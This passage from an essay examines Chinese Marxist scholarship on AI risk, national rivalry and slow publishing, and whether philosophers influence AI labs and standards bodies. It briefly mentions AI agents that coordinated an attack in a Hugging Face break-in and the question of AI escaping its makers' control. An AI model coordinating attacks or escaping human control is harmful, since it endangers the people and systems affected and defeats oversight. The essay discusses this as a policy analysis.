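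National rivalry could have a similar effect, independent of any philosophy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described China's leaders as acutely concerned about falling further behind the United States in advanced AI. In an interview in the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, accepted that China has a collective fear of missing a technological revolution. He added that China is now among the leaders in AI and so has a responsibility to explore the way forward. Even if a government wants both speed and control, a laboratory hurrying to catch up has less time for testing.

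Some of the silence may reflect slow publishing. The journal received Sun and Wang Jue's article in August 2025 and published it in May 2026. At that pace, an article submitted just after the Hugging Face break-in would appear around April 2027, so the journals of late 2026 can't yet show how Chinese Marxists will respond to agents that coordinate an attack. Slow publishing doesn't explain all of the silence, though, since Bengio and other scientists were calling for a pause in 2023.

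### Whether anyone listens to the philosophers

Even if the framing does divert these scholars, the practical effect depends on whether they influence anyone who builds or regulates AI. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* lists academia among the groups that shape Chinese AI governance, along with central and local government, companies and the public. Zhu (2022) writes in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* that Chinese scholars play a growing part in the national discussion of AI ethics. Both descriptions cover academics in general, so they don't show that Marxist philosophers have much influence.

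The scholars who have spoken most clearly about extreme risks are often scientists who run institutes. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* calls them an "influential minority". It quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, director of an AI institute at Tsinghua, who compared AI to nuclear technology and said humanity might have done better not to discover uranium and radium. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the biggest obstacle to coexistence lies "in humans, not AI", which many Marxists would accept.

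Philosophers outside Marxism have at least one route to the people who write standards. The advisers on the Fudan report include Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which houses TC260's secretariat, though his involvement doesn't prove that the report changed any standard. Policy also affects the philosophers' work. The Fudan team says that new government rules on AI ethics reviews in 2026 made its work more urgent.

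No public evidence shows that an article about dead labor has changed how a Chinese laboratory tests or releases its models. Marxist scholars probably have more influence through the compulsory political courses they teach, because their students include people who will later train large models. If lecturers tell these students that a tool can't escape its makers' control, some may believe it, though they will also learn about AI from their engineering professors and from the agents they use.
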